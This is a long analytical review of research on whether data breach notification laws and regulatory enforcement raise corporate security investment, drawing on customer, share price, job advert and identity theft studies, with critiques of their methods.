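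The reaction fades in most other settings too. Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, studied a hospitality firm that had exposed more than 380 million customer records. Its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. In India, digital payments on a food delivery platform fell by 9% relative to cash after a breach, but the gap had disappeared three months later, according to *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*. The same paper finds that breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. *When the Data Are Out* finds that users of a breached website searched less, sent fewer messages and deleted more of their photos, with hints of a return to normal by the third week.

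Medical data may be an exception. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research using phone location records from a quarter of Seattle's population. After a medical breach, 77% of consumers cut their visits by 18%, and the effect was still there ten months later.

Surveys suggest that the public reacts more harshly to breaches than these records do. Soon after the Home Depot breach, Dark Reading's *Nearly Half of Consumers Will Punish Breached Retailers During Holidays* reported a survey in which 51% of people said they take their business elsewhere after a breach. But 2016 research cited by OODA Loop put the share of customers lost at 11%, and found that 77% of respondents were very satisfied with the firm's response.

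The customer studies suggest that the penalty is modest and temporary, but a manager setting a security budget should still count it. A company that sells 6% less for two months loses 1% of its annual revenue.

### What investors do

Home Depot's shares rose about 2% after the disclosure, and some commentators concluded that the public was tired of hearing about breaches. As Dark Reading pointed out, the market as a whole may simply have been rising. Event studies deal with this by estimating how a share usually moves with the market and subtracting the movement one would have expected anyway:

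abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from the share's returns in an earlier period. If α is 0 and β is 1, and the market gains 0.5% while the share loses 0.4%, the abnormal return is −0.9%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement.

Share prices fall only slightly on average after a breach. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), a paper on thefts from cryptocurrency organisations, cites an analysis of 63 earlier studies in which the average abnormal return after a security breach was −0.953%. Smith, Vernon Richardson and Marcia Weidenmier Watson got a smaller figure, about −0.27%, when they compared breached companies with similar unbreached ones. They add in LSE Business Review that the difference disappeared within days, and that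 the two groups did not differ later in revenue, profitability or audit fees. Only rare catastrophic breaches were different. The share price of Equifax, a credit bureau, fell 18.4% after it reported a breach of more than 140 million people's data in 2017.

The type of data stolen also matters. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, looked only at attacks by outsiders and found an average fall of 0.84% over three days. The fall was 1.09% when the attackers took financial information, such as bank details or Social Security numbers, but was not statistically significant when they took other data. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, report an average loss of 5.21% for healthcare companies, against 0.89% for all incidents.

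Celeny and colleagues also question whether the overall average differs from zero. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to be similar, so their share prices move together, and a hundred incidents provide less information than a hundred unrelated events would. Incidents also make share prices more volatile. After correcting for both problems, they still estimated an average fall of 0.89%, but it was no longer statistically significant.

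There is some evidence that firms limit the fall in their share price after disclosing a breach by releasing good news on the same day. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* also finds an average fall of 0.27%, but each extra piece of good news could raise the return by 0.47%. One additional press release would therefore more than offset the average loss, and it would cost much less than a new monitoring system. The same study finds that disclosure laws made the share price reaction worse, which supports the case for such laws.

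Results over longer periods vary widely. Mishra (2026), in *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, studies 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people. The breached companies trailed the average of the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, by 0.8% after 51 trading days and by 4.9% after 251. Most of that gap opened months after investors had read the news, so something else about these companies may explain it. ISS, the firm behind the study, also sells cyber risk scores. Another study, cited in the cryptocurrency paper, matched each breached company with an unaffected one and found losses of 15% to 18% within a year, which is hard to reconcile with a difference that vanishes in days.

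### Small percentages and large sums

A 1% fall in market value is a large loss for the companies in these studies because they are very large. The average firm in the sample that Kamiya and colleagues used had a market value of about $59 billion, so a fall of 0.84% was a loss of $495 million, which would pay for a great deal of security. But averages like this mostly reflect the largest firms. Celeny and colleagues cite work by Romanosky on more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, roughly what a firm typically spends on IT security in a year. For a firm facing the median cost, modest spending on security may be entirely rational.

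Falls in share prices, like the total cost of a breach, reflect more than public exposure. Investors who learn that a company must rebuild its network will mark down its shares even if no customer hears about it. But Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, find that when attackers take financial information, shareholders lose much more than the firm's direct costs. The excess loss was larger at firms whose sales growth fell more, and smaller at firms whose boards had paid attention to risk before the attack. This gives boards some reason to prepare, and it is the best share price evidence against the claim that investors are indifferent.

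The sales evidence is also mixed. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), which summarizes an early version of the same research, reports that sales growth at attacked retailers fell by 5.4 percentage points. A loss of that size at Home Depot would be well within the interval for store sales.

### Reputation after a breach

*Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021) examines 45 companies between 2002 and 2018. It estimates that a firm's "reputational intangible capital", roughly the value of its good name, rose by 26–29% after an average breach but fell by 5–9% after the largest and most prominent ones. Both effects were concentrated in industries that sell to consumers.

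An earlier memo on this research from FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, attributes the gains to media exposure and familiarity. News coverage of a breach could well raise a brand's score without making anyone trust the company more. The increase also seems too large to be an effect of the breach, and with only 45 companies, a few fast-growing brands that happened to be breached could produce it. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite, that survey measures of brand strength are lower after a breach. The contrast between ordinary breaches and the very largest is more believable, because share prices show the same pattern. If only the largest breaches hurt companies, most managers can reasonably expect to avoid that harm.

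### Lawsuits and regulators

Much of what a breach can cost does not show up in revenue. According to Kamiya and colleagues, Target, which lost data on almost 70 million customers in 2013, reported $292 million in breach-related expenses, including settlements of class actions and state investigations. If cases like this were typical, disclosure could discipline firms even if no customers left.

Park (2019), in *Why information security law has been ineffective in addressing security vulnerabilities*, argues that the legal penalties usually fail too. Park studied breach notices filed in California from 2012 to 2016, along with court and agency records up to 2018, and distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. The first is that a company holds other people's data but bears little of the harm when thieves take it. Lawsuits ought to correct this, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs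 with a concrete injury, a requirement called standing, and people whose data has leaked often struggle to show one. Because American courts have been reluctant to grant standing, victims have become less likely to sue and less likely to win.

The second problem is that a breach can harm outsiders. An intruder who breaks into a payment card processor can get around even strong defences at other firms in the same chain, and a breach at a company holding data on a huge number of people can damage trust in the whole system. Park thinks regulators should concentrate on firms like these, but finds that they have pursued a few ordinary cases instead.

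Park's records are good evidence of how courts and agencies treated firms that had a breach, but much weaker evidence that the law failed to prevent breaches, because a firm that invested in security and kept intruders out had no notice to file. The same limitation applies to the California Attorney General's report on breaches from 2012 to 2015, which found that most resulted from security failures, according to Gavejian and Silver's *Reasonable Data Security Defined by California AG*. Vaaler and Greenwood found no systematic evidence that the notification laws reduced breaches.

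The law on lawsuits has also changed. Revision Legal's *California Data Breach Notification Law Update* explains that consumers can now claim between $100 and $750 each when a business covered by the state's privacy act exposes their unencrypted data. For a breach affecting 100,000 people, that is $10 million to $75 million. Firms without reasonable security are particularly exposed to these claims, so the liability is tied to a security standard. This makes Park's account of weak lawsuits less true of California today, but it doesn't strengthen the case for disclosure alone.

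### Managers' jobs and managers' fears

Executives may care more about their own positions than about a 1% fall in the share price. Walton College's *To Catch a Breach* recounts that Target's chief executive, chief information officer and chief information security officer all resigned after its breach. Such departures seem unusual, as NBER reports that chief executives of attacked firms were not significantly more likely to leave than those of other firms. But over the three years after an attack, their stock option awards fell by 6.6%, while their grants of restricted stock, which discourage risk-taking, rose by 10.4%.

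Breached firms also appear to spend more on security. Target announced $100 million of improvements when it acknowledged its breach. Akey and colleagues find that firms strengthened their IT security after a breach, although they also spent up to $1.85 million more a year on charity after events that hurt their reputation. Some of the evidence on security is indirect, such as the finding in the working paper version (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) that breached firms became 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports. A company that has just found intruders in its network also has a strong reason to improve its defences, whether or not it must tell anyone. These studies include no comparable firms that kept their breaches secret, so they can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being hacked.

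The more serious reply is that managers may act on the losses they fear rather than the average loss, as the Berkeley interviews and Murciano-Goroff's server records suggest. Hydari and colleagues answer with the example of Home Depot. Target's breach had been front-page news months earlier, yet thieves were still able to attack Home Depot's tills with a variant of the same malicious software. But Home Depot may have raised its security budget after Target's breach and spent the money too slowly or in the wrong place, so the example is not decisive.

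## The view that enforcement and the terms of the law do the work

A third group of researchers holds that firms invest in security less because of publicity than because a disclosed breach can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an investigation. On this view, a disclosure law's enforcement powers and exact terms matter more than the duty to disclose itself. Kesari argues in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role.

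On this view, enforcement can motivate firms to invest in security even if customers and investors soon forgive a breach, because a fine does not depend on their reaction. Bad publicity hurts any firm that discovers a breach, however careful it was, but a regulator can examine the firm's precautions and punish only careless firms. A regulator can also punish a firm for failing to monitor its network, which a notification duty alone does not do.

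In the simple model of the firm's choice, a fine adds to the firm's own loss from a breach. Suppose the firm loses $1 million per breach before any fine, and one breach in 50 brings the maximum fine. If the maximum is $500,000, fines add an average of $10,000 to the loss, and the firm spends about $101,000 on security. If the regulator fines twice as many breached firms, spending rises only to about $102,000. If the maximum instead rises to $17.5 million and fines stay as rare, spending rises to about $132,000.

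### Security jobs in British adverts

Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2022), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, studied how UK firms' demand for security staff responded to two legal changes. A 2015 reform made it easier for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to fine firms under one set of privacy rules. The Data Protection Act 2018, which implemented the GDPR, then raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

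Both reforms applied across the country, leaving no untreated region for comparison, so Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries. They collected 5,783 cases from 2012 to mid-2018 in which the ICO had taken action against a business, and counted the firms involved in each industry. They classed the quarter of industries with the most such firms as "exposed", assuming that managers there would care more about the ICO's powers.

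Koutroumpis and colleagues measured investment using a database of online job adverts from 2012 to 2020. They counted an advert as a cyber job if it listed at least one of 87 skills, such as malware analysis or network security. Their difference-in-differences estimate is how much more the share of cyber adverts rose in exposed industries than in others in the same local labour market. They also followed about 4,000 individual firms.

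| Comparison | Change after the 2015 reform | Change after the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Industries in the same local labour market | +0.264 percentage points (26%) | +0.535 points (52%) |
| The same, service industries only | +0.196 points (weakly significant) | +0.424 points (42%) |
| Individual firms | +0.048 points (37%) | +0.095 points (73%) |

The percentages are large because cyber jobs are rare. An increase of 0.535 percentage points is about one extra cyber job in every 190 adverts, and the firm-level increase of 0.095 points is about one in every 1,050. According to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), the median salary in adverts for core cyber security jobs was £55,000 in 2024. A firm that advertised 1,000 jobs in a year and filled the one extra cyber post would add roughly £50,000 to its annual wage bill.

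Slides that Koutroumpis and colleagues presented in August 2023 give the same main estimates.

Very few of the ICO actions behind the exposure ranking were penalties. In an average year, the ICO issued about five fines and three enforcement notices to businesses, and in about 807 cases it gave advice or asked for a single corrective step. An industry could therefore rank as highly exposed even if none of its firms had ever paid a fine. Industries with more firms also tend to rank higher, because the index is based on the number of firms that faced action, not their share of the industry. When Koutroumpis and colleagues gave more weight to severe actions, the estimates rose slightly, to 0.301 and 0.585 points. That fits the view that penalties matter, but the increases are well within the margin of error.

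### What the 2015 reform covered

The 2015 reform had little to do with data security. It amended the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which cover marketing calls, texts and emails, and the use of cookies to track people online. Before the reform, the ICO could fine a firm under these rules only if it proved that a violation had caused "substantial damage or distress". Afterwards it only had to show a serious violation. The regulations do require communications providers to safeguard their services, but most firms in the study are not such providers. A retailer that lost its customers' card details came under the Data Protection Act, where the maximum fine stayed at £500,000 until 2018.

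The GDPR is a more likely cause of the extra hiring than the fines for nuisance calls, though those fines may have made managers more nervous of the ICO in general. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare, and the estimated effect of the 2015 reform covers much the same period. Across local labour markets, exposed industries did not pull clearly ahead until 2017.

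The national averages also show a smaller change than the regression. In exposed industries, the share of cyber adverts rose from 1.06% in 2015 to an average of 1.26% in 2016 to 2018. In other industries, it rose from 1.32% to 1.45%. The difference between the increases is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.264 in the regression. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on how the regression weights and adjusts for different places and industries. The 26% figure is weak evidence that more frequent fines raise security investment.

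### Several changes in 2018

The larger effect after the 2018 Act is harder to dismiss, because the Act did deal with data security. But the Act also introduced the GDPR's breach notification duties, so supporters of disclosure could cite the same result. Exposed industries faced both changes at once, so comparing industries can't separate their effects.

Some of the hiring may not have been for security. The GDPR made many organisations appoint a data protection officer and gave people new rights over their data. The study's list of 87 cyber skills includes "data privacy" and "information governance", so an advert for someone to handle customers' requests for their data could count as a cyber job even if that person does nothing to keep intruders out.

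Another problem is that the pandemic could have raised the share of adverts for cyber jobs by reducing other recruitment. This could explain part of the jump in exposed industries' extra gain since 2015, which in the national averages was 0.26 percentage points in 2019 and 0.55 in 2020. If an industry places 10,000 adverts, including 142 for cyber jobs, the cyber share is 1.42%, the figure for exposed industries in 2019. If it then places the same number of cyber adverts but cuts its total to 8,160, the share rises to 1.74%, the figure for 2020, although the industry is seeking no more security staff. The regression allows for a general fall in recruitment in each area, but not for a fall that was larger for shops than for factories.

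The 2019 gain does not have this problem, and it is about half the size of the 2020 gain. The GDPR as a whole probably led some firms to look for more security and privacy staff, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the share due to fines is unknown.

### Adverts as a measure of investment

Job adverts are closer to spending than most of the proxies in this field, since staff cost money and firms rarely advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. But an advert may go unanswered, or the new hire may only replace someone who has left. A firm that hires an outside security company or buys better software places no adverts itself, and any increase in adverts may appear in the security company's industry instead.

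Adverts also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the law. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) reports that adverts for core cyber jobs had fallen 32% by 2023, and mentions a difficult economy and job cuts at technology companies. The maximum fine did not change in that period. Koutroumpis and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring cyber jobs as a share of all adverts.

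Differences between firms give their result some support, because a law on personal data ought to have most effect on firms that hold a lot of it. Firms that had already been recruiting people to manage and analyse data raised their share of cyber adverts by 0.13 points after the 2018 Act, while other firms showed no significant change. The increase was 0.28 points at firms that had been hiring for cloud computing skills, but these firms would probably have needed more security staff anyway as they moved their systems online.

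The effect also varied with firms' cash reserves. At firms with large reserves, it doubled from 0.065 points after the 2015 reform to 0.135 after the 2018 Act, while at firms with small reserves it rose only from 0.053 to 0.071. A higher maximum fine may do little to improve security at a firm that can't afford to hire.

Actual fines cannot easily explain why hiring rose further after 2018, because the ICO issued fewer fines and enforcement notices to businesses after the Act than in the years just before it. If enforcement was the cause, managers must have been reacting to the new maximum fine. Their fear of fines could fade in the same way as fear of publicity if they have since noticed how seldom the ICO imposes large ones. Slaughter and May, a law firm, counts two GDPR fines by the ICO in 2024 and six in 2025. The 2025 fines totalled more than £20 million, including £14 million for the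 outsourcing company Capita.

### Firms entering and leaving

Koutroumpis and colleagues also looked for drawbacks. After the 2018 Act, the entry rate of new firms in exposed industries was 1.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the exit rate was 0.7 points higher. The average entry and exit rates were 12% and 7%, so an industry with 1,000 firms would gain about 106 new firms a year instead of 120 and lose 77 instead of 70. They conclude that strict data protection improves security but discourages new businesses.

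The timing makes this doubtful. The rate of departure rose by 0.9 points after the 2015 reform, more than after the 2018 Act. The 2015 reform was an amendment on marketing calls, which seems unlikely to have closed more firms than the GDPR did. The June 2016 vote to leave the EU fell in the same period and may have hurt finance and retail, two of the sectors with the most ICO cases. If something other than the law was closing firms in the exposed industries, it could also have changed whom those firms recruited.

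### Identity theft and the terms of state laws

The American evidence on the terms of disclosure laws mostly concerns harm to consumers. Kesari used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2000 to 2020 to study which provisions of state notification laws were followed by fewer reports per 100,000 people.

His method, staggered synthetic control, compares each state with a weighted blend of states without the provision, much as Murciano-Goroff did for California. The effect in a given year is then

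actual rate − (*w*₁ × rate in state 1 + *w*₂ × rate in state 2 + …)

where the weights *w* make the average match the state's own rate as closely as possible before the provision took effect. Suppose a state has 100 reports per 100,000 people, and two other states have 80 and 120. An equal blend of the two also gives 100. If their rates later rise to 90 and 130, the blend predicts 110. If the actual rate is 104, the method attributes a reduction of six reports to the law. In practice the blend has to match over several years, not just one.

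Because states acted in different years, each needs its own blend, and some blends may match badly. Choosing the blends to match only on average can hide large errors for individual states that cancel out. Kesari's version balances the match for each state against the average match, then averages the effects across states.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
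| Any notification law | −4.50 | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −10.67 | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling consumers | −7.88 | −9.3% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.66 | −3.4% |
| Notice for encrypted data if the key is also stolen | −15.65 | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.9% |

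The estimate for notification laws in general is close to the earlier one in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, 2021), which puts the average reduction in identity theft at 5.7% between 2002 and 2009. The new finding is that some additions to the basic duty seem to matter more than the duty itself. Notice to a regulator has almost three times the effect of a right to sue, which fits Park's account of how often such lawsuits fail.

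Kesari also converts the results into dollars, assuming that each identity theft costs its victim $6,900 in losses and time. He puts the national cost of having no low-risk exemption at $345 million, but his estimate of 5.15 extra reports per 100,000 people works out to about $117 million. Reaching $345 million would require 15.15 extra reports per 100,000 people.

### How reliable the ranking is

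The ranking of provisions is less certain than the table suggests. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margins of error. The blends match some provisions better than others, and they match fixed deadlines by far the worst on average. Results also vary widely between states. For example, reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states let individuals sue.

States also tend to adopt several provisions together. Kesari tests one provision at a time and controls for factors such as age, education and internet access, but not for the rest of the law. If a state's first notification law already required notice to the attorney general, the 9.6% estimate for that provision also includes the effect of notifying consumers, and the provision itself may have added much less.

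According to Kesari, a 2016 study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff, which used an ordinary regression and data up to 2015, reached different conclusions about half of the additional provisions. Like Kesari, they linked notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and a right to sue with less identity theft. But they linked fixed deadlines and rules on encrypted data with more identity theft, and their result on low-risk exemptions was also the opposite of Kesari's. Kesari's method is better suited to finding causes, but results that change direction with the method and the years covered are a poor basis for drafting a law.

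The larger estimates are also hard to reconcile with the share of identity theft that breaches cause, which Romanosky cites as up to 30% of known cases. If the share is 30%, a 9.6% fall in all reports means that notice to regulators prevented about a third of the identity theft that breaches would otherwise have caused. Kesari notes that only 9% to 30% of consumers take up credit freezes or identity protection when firms offer them. Even if those services worked perfectly, consumers could hardly have prevented that much theft by themselves. Either firms also improved their security, or the estimate is too high. The second seems more likely, given the other problems.

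The residence problem has the opposite effect, since a national firm that responds to one state's law may also protect people elsewhere. Kesari cites research by Jens Frankenreiter, who found no evidence of a similar spillover in the privacy policies of American firms that comply with the GDPR in Europe. But a firm can easily write a separate privacy policy for each market. It would be harder to give customers in Ohio weaker protection than customers in California when their records are in the same database.

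### Protecting consumers or changing firms

Notice to credit agencies and fixed deadlines could reduce identity theft without any increase in security investment, because they help consumers after a breach. Kesari interprets his results this way. He thinks provisions that help consumers protect themselves have sizable effects, while damage to a firm's reputation does little on its own to improve security.

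Requiring firms to notify a regulator could work through either route. State attorneys general can demand changes to a firm's security, seek compensation for consumers and impose penalties, and a group of them obtained $148 million from Uber over a breach. A manager who knows that every breach report will reach an attorney general has more reason to invest beforehand. But Kesari's data don't include what firms spent, so they can't show whether managers reacted this way.

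The result for low-risk breaches may be more informative about investment. Kesari found less identity theft where firms can decide for themselves that a breach is harmless and keep quiet about it, although one would expect more. He suggests that firms may have built better security to qualify for the exemption, or improved it through the investigations that the exemption requires. New Jersey, for example, makes a firm keep a written record of its reasons for five years. For anyone drafting a law, this is the most interesting suggestion in the study, because it would mean that a firm invests more when good precautions can exempt it from disclosure. But Kesari did not test it, and Sullivan and Maniff's opposite result is a reason for caution.

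States are still changing the terms of their laws. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) reports that only 20 states set a fixed number of days for telling consumers. California joined them with its 2025 amendment, which gives firms 30 days. If a breach affects at least 500 residents, the firm must also notify the attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers. The new deadline should help Californians freeze their credit sooner, but it gives firms little extra reason to prevent breaches.

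## Whether data breaches fell after notification laws

If the state notification laws led firms to invest in useful security, data breaches should have become rarer after the laws took effect. Vaaler and Greenwood found no change in the number of breaches or of records lost, whatever the type of law, but Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that breaches fell significantly.

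Both studies use difference-in-differences and the staggered adoption of the laws, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Vaaler and Greenwood | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A state in a given year | An individual firm |
| Sample | 50 states and the District of Columbia, 2005 to 2019 | Probably listed companies |
| Who counts as covered | Breaches attributed to a state with a law in force | Firms "subject to" a law, probably judged by the state of their headquarters |
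| Breaches counted | Entries in a public database compiled from officials and the media | Incidents at the firm, including both internal breaches and outside attacks |
| Result | No significant change | Significant fall |

The sample in the second column is inferred, because Kim and colleagues examined whether firms repaired weaknesses in their internal controls, and mainly listed companies have to report such weaknesses. The study's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

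### How precise the null result is

Vaaler and Greenwood estimated the effect on the number of breaches with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts:

ln(expected breaches) = *β* × law + state effect + year effect

The law term is 1 when a state has a notification law in force and 0 when it doesn't. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California having more breaches than Rhode Island, and the year effect removes national trends. The law's effect in percentage terms is e^*β* − 1. The estimate of *β* is −0.039, a fall of about 4%, with a standard error of 0.117, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 24% fall to a 21% rise.

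They repeated the analysis for different kinds of breach, firm and law. Converting their coefficients in the same way gives these results:

| What they measured | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches, any notification law | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Breaches caused by outsiders | 0% | −26% to +35% |
| Breaches with internal causes, such as employee error | +11% | −18% to +49% |
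| Breaches at firms outside the S&P 500 | −5% | −24% to +19% |
| Breaches, 2005 to 2010 only | +8% | −15% to +39% |
| Breaches, laws that let individuals sue | +12% | −42% to +119% |
| Breaches, laws that require notice to the attorney general | +2% | −25% to +39% |
| Records lost, any notification law | +16% | −71% to +356% |

These intervals are much too wide to show that the effect is close to zero, although Vaaler and Greenwood describe their findings as "precisely estimated nulls". The main estimate is compatible with a law preventing a fifth of all breaches, which would be a considerable success, and the estimate for records lost is compatible with almost any effect.

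Their claim of precision depends on a generous definition of a negligible effect, which is any effect smaller than 36% of the outcome's standard deviation. For records, that threshold is 1.74 on the logarithmic scale, so even an 82% fall would count as negligible. For breaches, the threshold is 6.75 a year. The database holds only about ten breaches per state per year, so the effect of a law that halved them in an average state would also count as negligible.

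They also appear to compare different units. They describe *β* as a change in the number of breaches and compare its value, −0.039, with the threshold of 6.75. But a Poisson regression coefficient normally measures a change in the logarithm of the expected number. If *β* were a change in the number itself, its margin of error would be a quarter of a breach per state per year, which is implausibly small for data this variable.

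Another check compared the estimated effects of the laws with estimates produced by assigning the laws to states at random 1,000 times. Most of the real estimates were similar to the random ones, so the result could easily be noise. But when the noise is large, a real fall of 15% could also look like noise.

Near the end of their paper, Vaaler and Greenwood estimate that reliable results on breach numbers would need a sample 2.6 to 5.5 times as large, and they advise caution in concluding that the laws failed. With 51 jurisdictions, 2.6 times the sample means about 39 years of data. Collecting more years of data would hardly help, because every state has had a law since 2018, leaving no state without one for comparison.

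The finding that no type of law worked is also weaker than it sounds, because some of the types barely differ. The results for laws that apply when someone acquires data are identical to those for all laws, and the results for laws that require notice to individuals are nearly so. The estimate for notice to the attorney general is too imprecise to contradict Kesari, who linked that provision to about 10% less identity theft.

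Vaaler and Greenwood also tested state laws that directly regulate how firms secure personal data. Breaches rose by an estimated 5% after those laws, with an interval from −14% to +28%. Vaaler and Greenwood conclude that state data security law in general is "toothless". But the data may be too noisy to reveal the effect of either these laws or notification laws, since the data show no effect even from laws that order firms to protect data.

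### Comparisons with states that already had laws

Finding a comparison group is also difficult. The breach data don't cover the period before the laws in California and the 11 states that Vaaler and Greenwood count as adopting in 2005. Most other states had adopted laws by 2009, which left few states without one for comparison.

A regression of this kind therefore also uses states that already have laws as a comparison group. This comparison is valid if each law has its full effect at once, but not if the effect grows over time. Suppose a law reduces breaches by 5% a year for several years while firms replace old systems. In a state that adopted its law in 2006, breaches are still falling when another state adopts one in 2009. Breaches then fall by 5% in both states, so the comparison shows no effect from the second law.

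Vaaler and Greenwood report how much each type of comparison contributes to their estimate for records lost:

| Comparison | Weight | Average estimate (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| States with a new law against states that had not yet adopted | 15% | −1.519 |
| Later adopters against earlier adopters | 47% | +0.589 |
| Adopters against states with a law throughout the data | 38% | +0.244 |

Only the comparison in the top row uses states without a law, and its estimate is a 78% fall in records lost. The other two comparisons carry 85% of the weight and make the overall estimate positive. The 78% figure has no margin of error, but it is surely very uncertain, since even the estimate from all the data is very imprecise. Vaaler and Greenwood see no weighting problem in these figures. They also applied a newer method that avoids comparisons with states already under a law, and it showed no clear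 fall in records lost either. But neither check works with Poisson regression, so they could not use them on the number of breaches, which is the more informative outcome.

Some of the adoption dates are also doubtful. Vaaler and Greenwood date Florida's law to 2014 and Texas's to 2009, the years of the statutes now in force, but both states had passed notification laws in 2005. They therefore count two of the largest states as having no law in years when firms already had to notify residents of breaches. Errors like this tend to push the estimated effect towards zero.

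### Following firms instead of states

A state's total can rise because more companies move there or existing ones collect more data, and Vaaler and Greenwood's regression does not adjust for either. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by following individual firms.

Breaches also fell more at firms with more to lose from a disclosed breach, as one would expect if the laws worked. These were firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data and firms with more digital and other intangible assets. The drop was also larger in states with stricter privacy protection, which supports the view that enforcement matters, although those states may differ in many other ways.

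Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that managers had acted. Firms subject to the laws were more likely than other firms to appoint executives who specialised in information technology, and to repair IT weaknesses in their internal controls. These steps take money and staff time, but a new chief information officer may spend most of the budget on a sales system. The controls that listed companies report on protect the accuracy of their accounts, so a firm could restrict who can alter its ledger and still leave its customer database exposed. These measures show more attention to IT management, some of which was probably for security.

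The main doubt arises because notification laws apply according to where customers live, rather than where the company is based. If the study classed an Ohio retailer with Californian customers as not subject to a notification law until Ohio acted in 2006, the comparison should understate the effect of notification, which makes a significant fall more impressive. But the fall is also harder to explain, because Ohio's law changed little for a company that already had to notify Californians. Managers may take more notice of their own state's attorney general and local newspapers, or something else may have changed in the adopting states at about the same time.

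The two results do not necessarily conflict. Suppose listed companies account for 15% of the breaches in a state, and the law reduces their breaches by 20% while other organisations do nothing. The state's total then falls by 3%, which is close to Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate of 4% and too small to distinguish from zero in their data. They tried to separate firms by size by excluding the S&P 500, but this does not test the explanation because it removes only the 500 or so largest listed companies and leaves thousands of others in the data.

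Another firm-level study, *Fool Me Twice?*, uses breaches from 2005 to 2016 to examine whether firms that have had one breach go on to have more. It finds that provisions that make a breach more costly reduce later breaches by up to 47%. That figure is the largest of several estimates, and it concerns firms that had already been breached, which have good reason to improve their security anyway. The study is better evidence that a law's terms matter than of how disclosure affects firms that have never had to disclose.

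### What the breach records miss

These studies can count only publicly known breaches, and notification laws make more of them public. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a working paper by Bernold Nieuwesteeg that used the same database for 2005 to 2012. It found that the laws significantly increased the number of notifications, though firms still reported only a very small share of breaches.

Even a modest increase in reporting could account for the null result. The change in recorded breaches is

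recorded after ÷ recorded before = (actual after ÷ actual before) × (share recorded after ÷ share recorded before)

Vaaler and Greenwood found that recorded breaches fell by 4%, which is the fall they would have seen if actual breaches had dropped by 20% and the share that reached the database had risen from 20% to 24%. Their checks on healthcare breaches and on breaches from sources other than attorneys general also showed no significant change, but those checks address only state registers, not letters and press coverage.

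State breach records also differ in what they include. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) notes that states differ in what a notice must contain, which breaches are exempt and whether the state publishes the data, and that they regularly amend these rules. One breach can also require notices to several attorneys general. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a 2021 breach at Volkswagen and Audi's American business that exposed data on more than three million people. Only 19 jurisdictions had a public archive of breaches at the time, and several of those had no entry for this breach. Indiana's archive had a single line, which listed 875 affected residents.

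Better reporting cannot explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found, since it would make recorded breaches rise. Less monitoring could, because a firm that stops looking for intruders finds fewer breaches to report. The repairs to IT controls make this less likely as a general explanation, but they do not rule it out. Less monitoring is a bigger concern for the findings of *Fool Me Twice?*, because a firm gains less from finding a second breach when the penalty for it is harsher.

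### Identity theft over a longer period

Identity theft provides a second test that does not depend on breach records. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. The estimate in an earlier draft was 5.7%.

Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports that an even earlier version, with data up to 2007, estimated a reduction of only 2%, which was not statistically significant. A trade newspaper announced that the laws did not reduce identity theft. *Please read more carefully*, a blog post from May 2008, objected that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and that the data might not be good enough. Two more years of data then produced a significant result. Vaaler and Greenwood's null result on breaches calls for the same caution.

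Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the identity theft analysis with their own method. For 2005 to 2010 they found a 5.1% fall (interval 1.1% to 8.9%), which supports the earlier finding. For 2005 to 2019 the estimated fall was 3.1% and not significant. They concluded that the laws reduced identity theft only temporarily, and suggested that criminals' methods changed in the 2010s as markets for stolen identities grew.

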